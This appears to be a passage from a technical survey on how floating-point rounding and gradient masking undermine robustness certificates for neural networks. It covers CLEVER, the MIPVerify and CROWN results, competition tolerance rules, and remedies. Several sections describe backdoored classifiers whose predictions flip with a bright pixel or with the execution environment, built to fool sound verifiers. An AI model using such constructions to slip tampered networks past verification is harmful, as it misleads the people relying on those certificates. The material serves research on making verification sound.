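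Ian Goodfellow argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that CLEVER's estimate of a lower bound is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. If a network's gradients are small at the sampled points but large elsewhere, CLEVER underestimates the Lipschitz constant K and overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Attacks that follow the gradient can fail on the same networks, so small gradients may explain both a high CLEVER score and a failed attack.

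The one-input example that PGD often misses shows how this happens. Its margin is

h(t) = 0.5 + 0.3t − 4.5·ReLU(t − 0.8),

with t between −1 and 1 and an original value of 0. The slope is 0.3 over the first nine tenths of the ball and −4.2 over the last tenth. Ten random samples all miss the last tenth 35% of the time, and the estimate of K is then 0.3. The resulting distance is 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67, which is larger than the whole ball, although there is an adversarial example at about 0.976. The true K of 4.2 gives a distance of 0.12, which is very cautious but correct. Ten PGD restarts fail equally often here, and for the same reason.

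Later in 2018, Weng and colleagues extended CLEVER to networks whose first step has no useful gradient, by replacing that step with a smooth approximation. This addresses one source of misleading gradients, but the result is still an estimate. An adversarial example within the CLEVER distance therefore shows that the estimate was too high, but it isn't evidence of a bug, because a correct implementation could produce the same number.

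## When rounding error sets a proof against an attack

An attack can find an adversarial example for a certified instance even when the verifier has no bug. Most verifiers prove a statement about the network in exact, real-number arithmetic, but an attack runs the network on a computer, which rounds after almost every operation. When the margin is close to zero, its exact and computed values can have different signs.

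### How the order of addition changes a prediction

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in the 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit one. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits, and the margin is the sum of 10, 0.04, 0.04, −10 and −0.05. The exact sum is 0.03, so the prediction is correct.

Adding from left to right, the computer gets 10.04, which it rounds to 10.0. The second 0.04 disappears in the same way. Subtracting 10 leaves zero, and the final margin is −0.05, so the network misclassifies the input. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08, then 10.08, which it rounds to 10.1. The final margin is then 0.05, and the network classifies the same input correctly.

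The 32-bit floating-point format also rounds, but on a finer scale. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers are about a millionth apart. Just above 16,777,216 they are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 returns 16,777,216.

A neuron in the first layer of a fully connected MNIST network adds 784 products, and the network file does not specify the order. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that exchange formats such as ONNX, which the verification competition uses, omit these details. Fast convolution routines regroup the sums, and a library may choose a different routine for another graphics card or batch size. An image's scores can therefore depend slightly on how many other images the computer processes with it. According to *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations up to a tolerance,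 results on deployed systems also vary with how operations are merged and scheduled.

Let ĥ(x) be the margin that one particular system computes at x, and suppose it differs from the exact margin h(x) by at most δ anywhere in the ball. If L is a valid lower bound on the exact margin, then

ĥ(x) ≥ h(x) − δ ≥ L − δ.

A certificate therefore carries over to the deployed network if L is greater than δ. If a verifier certifies whenever L is positive, its certificates are not guaranteed to carry over when L is between 0 and δ.

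Murray (2026) stresses in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can also affect the verifier's calculation. If rounding pushes the computed L above the true minimum, the certificate may be false even for the exact network. A program can compute the exact margin at the attack's point using fractions, because floating-point weights and pixels are fractions and a ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares. If that margin is zero or negative, the certificate is false, but if it is positive, the point refutes only the claim that the deployed network is robust.

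### Conflicts close to the decision boundary

Inputs with a tiny positive minimum margin exist for practically every network. Jia and Rinard (2020) prove this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. As one image gradually changes into another, the minimum margin over the surrounding ball varies continuously. If it starts positive and ends negative, it passes through every small positive value on the way.

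They used this to find false robustness claims by MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They dimmed a certified image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, and started from the point where MIPVerify calculated the lowest margin. Then they made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels, staying within the ball, until the computed margin fell below zero. At this scale, rounding makes the scores fluctuate almost at random, so gradients are little help.

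They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the convolutions:

| Convolution routine | MNIST, successes out of 32 | CIFAR-10, successes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, and 32 of the successes were with Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors. The weights are the same in every row, so whether MIPVerify's claim is correct can depend on which routine runs the network.

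Loose verifiers have some accidental protection, because they rarely certify an input so close to the boundary. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. This protection fails if an attacker can choose the weights, and Jia and Rinard built a network on which CROWN also gave a false certificate.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) also uses specially designed networks, but with a much larger error. The networks contain very large numbers that should cancel and leave a small one. When MIPVerify's solver combined them in a different order, the small number was lost, as 0.04 was above, and the solver could no longer detect the adversarial examples. MIPVerify missed them in all 8,500 settings tested, with each of three solvers. The exact network is not robust either, so the certificate is false in both senses.

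Zombori and colleagues also hid such a construction inside an MNIST network, as a backdoor that changes the prediction when a certain pixel is bright. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this attack because the large numbers no longer cancel exactly. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible, and argue that a verifier should cover the network as it runs in practice, whatever the order of the additions.

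### Networks that change with their environment

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which uses exact arithmetic, from each deployed network, which uses a particular precision and order of operations. A verifier that avoids errors in its own arithmetic can still give the wrong answer about a deployed network, because it may correctly bound only the theoretical network's outputs.

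Szász and colleagues built networks in which, as Murray describes it, the execution environment triggers a backdoor, for example through its numerical precision or the order in which it adds numbers. Such a network can behave as the verifier expects in one environment and flip its predictions in another. They say this misleads every sound verifier they know of.

Suppose that a network of this kind misclassifies nearly every image in 32-bit arithmetic. A PGD attack run in that arithmetic would give a U close to zero before taking any steps. A high V would then normally be overwhelming evidence that the verifier is unsound. Here, however, the certificates could all be true of the theoretical network and still be useless to anyone who runs it in 32 bits.

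Murray isolated the same effect with a verifier that uses exact arithmetic. The verifier multiplies a bound on the network's slope by ε and certifies an image if the margin is larger than the result. Its developers had proved it correct for networks computed without rounding, so only rounding in the network itself could produce a conflict.

Murray ran PGD on every certified test image at the usual ℓ2 radius, using three ordinary 32-bit networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The attack, restricted to images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, refuted no certificates. A separate search near the decision boundary found conflicts, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, conflicts occurred at radii up to about 0.009.

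Murray then altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. PGD now refuted 24 of those certificates, along with 204 on the altered Fashion MNIST network and 370 on the altered CIFAR-10 network, and more certificates on all three may be false.

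In a network trained in the usual way, few test images are likely to have a minimum margin within a millionth of zero, so rounding should hardly affect gaps of tens or hundreds of images like those in earlier sections. A network from an untrusted source may have been altered like the ones above, so a real-number certificate is weak evidence of how it will behave.

### Which counterexamples the competition accepts

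The organisers of the 2025 competition found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so a point that violated the property on one machine might satisfy it on the machine that checked the results. Kaulen and colleagues therefore report two sets of scores, one with no tolerance and one that accepts a counterexample if it comes within 10⁻⁶ of a violation.

This small tolerance had a large effect on the number of answers marked incorrect:

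| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For every tool, the increase in errors equals the drop in correct "unsat" answers. The tolerance therefore caused accepted certificates to be counted as errors, and NNV fell from fifth place to sixth. Some of those certificates may have been correct proofs of the original property. SobolBox's "unsat" answers are not proofs, so many of its additional errors could be real.

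A tolerance on the input causes a more basic problem, because it enlarges the ball. The example network has margin 1.2 − |x|, so with ε = 1.19995 the smallest margin in the ball is 0.00005, and a verifier is right to certify the instance. If the organisers accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the ball, another tool can submit x = 1.2 as a counterexample, since the margin there is zero. This counterexample is valid only for the enlarged ball, so the organisers must either count two contradictory answers as correct or penalise a correct proof.

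The 2026 rules remove the tolerance on inputs and keep one for outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe how the organisers ran each submitted input with fixed versions of the software, on the CPU of the machine type that the team had chosen. For a robustness instance, the possible results are:

| Submitted input | Margin in the reference run | Result for the tool that reports it | Can it refute another tool's certificate? |
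|---|---|---|---|
| In the ball | Zero or negative | Full points | Yes |
| In the ball | Positive, up to 10⁻⁴ | Full points | No |
| In the ball | Above 10⁻⁴ | Incorrect | No |
| Outside the ball, however slightly | Any | Incorrect | No |

The second row covers a tool that found a genuine violation that the reference run computes slightly differently. Another tool may have certified the same instance, so two contradictory answers can still both earn points. But the other tool no longer loses 150 points because of the borderline counterexample, which the results list in a separate category.

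The rule makes the decision reproducible, but it doesn't establish what the network would output in exact arithmetic. The reference run also rounds, so a margin of −10⁻⁷ in that run might be positive in exact arithmetic. The rule could therefore accept such a counterexample and mark a verifier as wrong even though its proof is correct.

### Stating which arithmetic the PGD bound refers to

The inequality V ≤ R ≤ U holds when all three numbers refer to the same arithmetic. U is guaranteed to bound a real-number verifier's V only if the adversarial examples used to compute U also fool the network in exact arithmetic. If the attack runs in 32-bit arithmetic, V can exceed U even when the verifier is correct, because some of those examples may fool the network only in 32-bit arithmetic. This mismatch is common, since Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum among the verifiers that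 assume real arithmetic throughout.

Anyone publishing a bound from an attack should report the attack's numerical precision, software version and hardware. It also helps to rerun the network on each adversarial input the attack found, first in the reference environment and then in 64-bit or exact arithmetic. If the margin stays clearly negative, rounding does not explain the disagreement between the attack and the proof.

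Attack code usually stops at the first negative margin, which may be only just below zero. A few more steps often push the margin lower, making rounding error a less likely explanation. A margin of −10⁻⁴ is a reasonable target because it matches the competition's output tolerance. SoundnessBench's planted counterexamples have margins of about −0.01, well below that target.

Borderline points, whose sign still depends on the environment, belong in a separate count. Suppose 840 images survive the attack, and the only adversarial examples found for three others are borderline. For a real-number verifier, reporting U = 843 is the cautious choice, because treating a successful attack as a failure can only raise the bound. If exact evaluation later confirms the three examples, U falls to 840. For a user who will run the network in the attack's environment, all three examples are already real, so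 U is 840.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest idea is to leave a margin for error, for example by verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the error is smaller than the margin. An attacker who controls the weights can also make the error larger.

**Outward rounding** protects the verifier's own calculation from rounding error. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, instead of rounding to the nearest number. With three significant digits, the sum 1.23 + 0.0456 = 1.2756 becomes the range from 1.27 to 1.28, which contains the exact result. The ranges widen a little at each step, so the verifier may certify fewer inputs. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this respect on CPUs, but they don't claim this for GPUs.

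Computing with exact fractions avoids the widening but is slow. Murray reports that computing the slope bounds for one CIFAR-10 network exactly takes tens of hours. A 64-bit calculation that tracks its own rounding error takes 19.5 seconds and gives practically the same bounds.

Neither technique covers rounding in the deployed network, which requires a bound on δ. Murray's method computes one for the whole ball and certifies an image only if the margin is large enough to absorb it. A second version tightens the bound by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic as well. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks:

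| Network | Real arithmetic assumed | Sound for 32 bits | Sound, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The method rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier searches and takes a few milliseconds per input. It certifies no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic but loses no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, so running the network at higher precision is an alternative if the extra computation is acceptable.

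On CIFAR-10, accounting for rounding more than doubles the gap between the attack's upper bound and the share of inputs certified. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the inputs are not robust, so a sound verifier can certify at most 66.6%. The gap is 20.5 percentage points with real-number certificates and 47.7 with the basic 32-bit method. The additional 27.2 points arise because the bound on δ is too loose to certify those inputs, which may still be robust.

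Accounting for rounding can reduce the number of certified inputs even more with other methods. GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, can add an allowance for the network's rounding at each step of its analysis, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. On the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the share of images both certified and correctly classified from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's set-up accounted for only part of the rounding.

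Both methods rely on a model of how the computer rounds, so the guarantee may not hold on hardware that treats very small numbers differently or merges operations. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest that verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Libraries that always add in the same order would make this easier, but *TAO* notes that they are slower and take engineering effort.

Verifying the deployed code removes the gap between model and implementation. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems written in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and most could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. This approach is still far from practical for the networks in the competition.

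The activation function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the code, even if it were correct in exact arithmetic.

The last option is to change the network so that rounding cannot affect its output. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps that are coarse enough that rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error. Their binarized networks are an extreme case of this, and a verifier can verify them exactly. The designer must accept these restrictions from the start, and there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.
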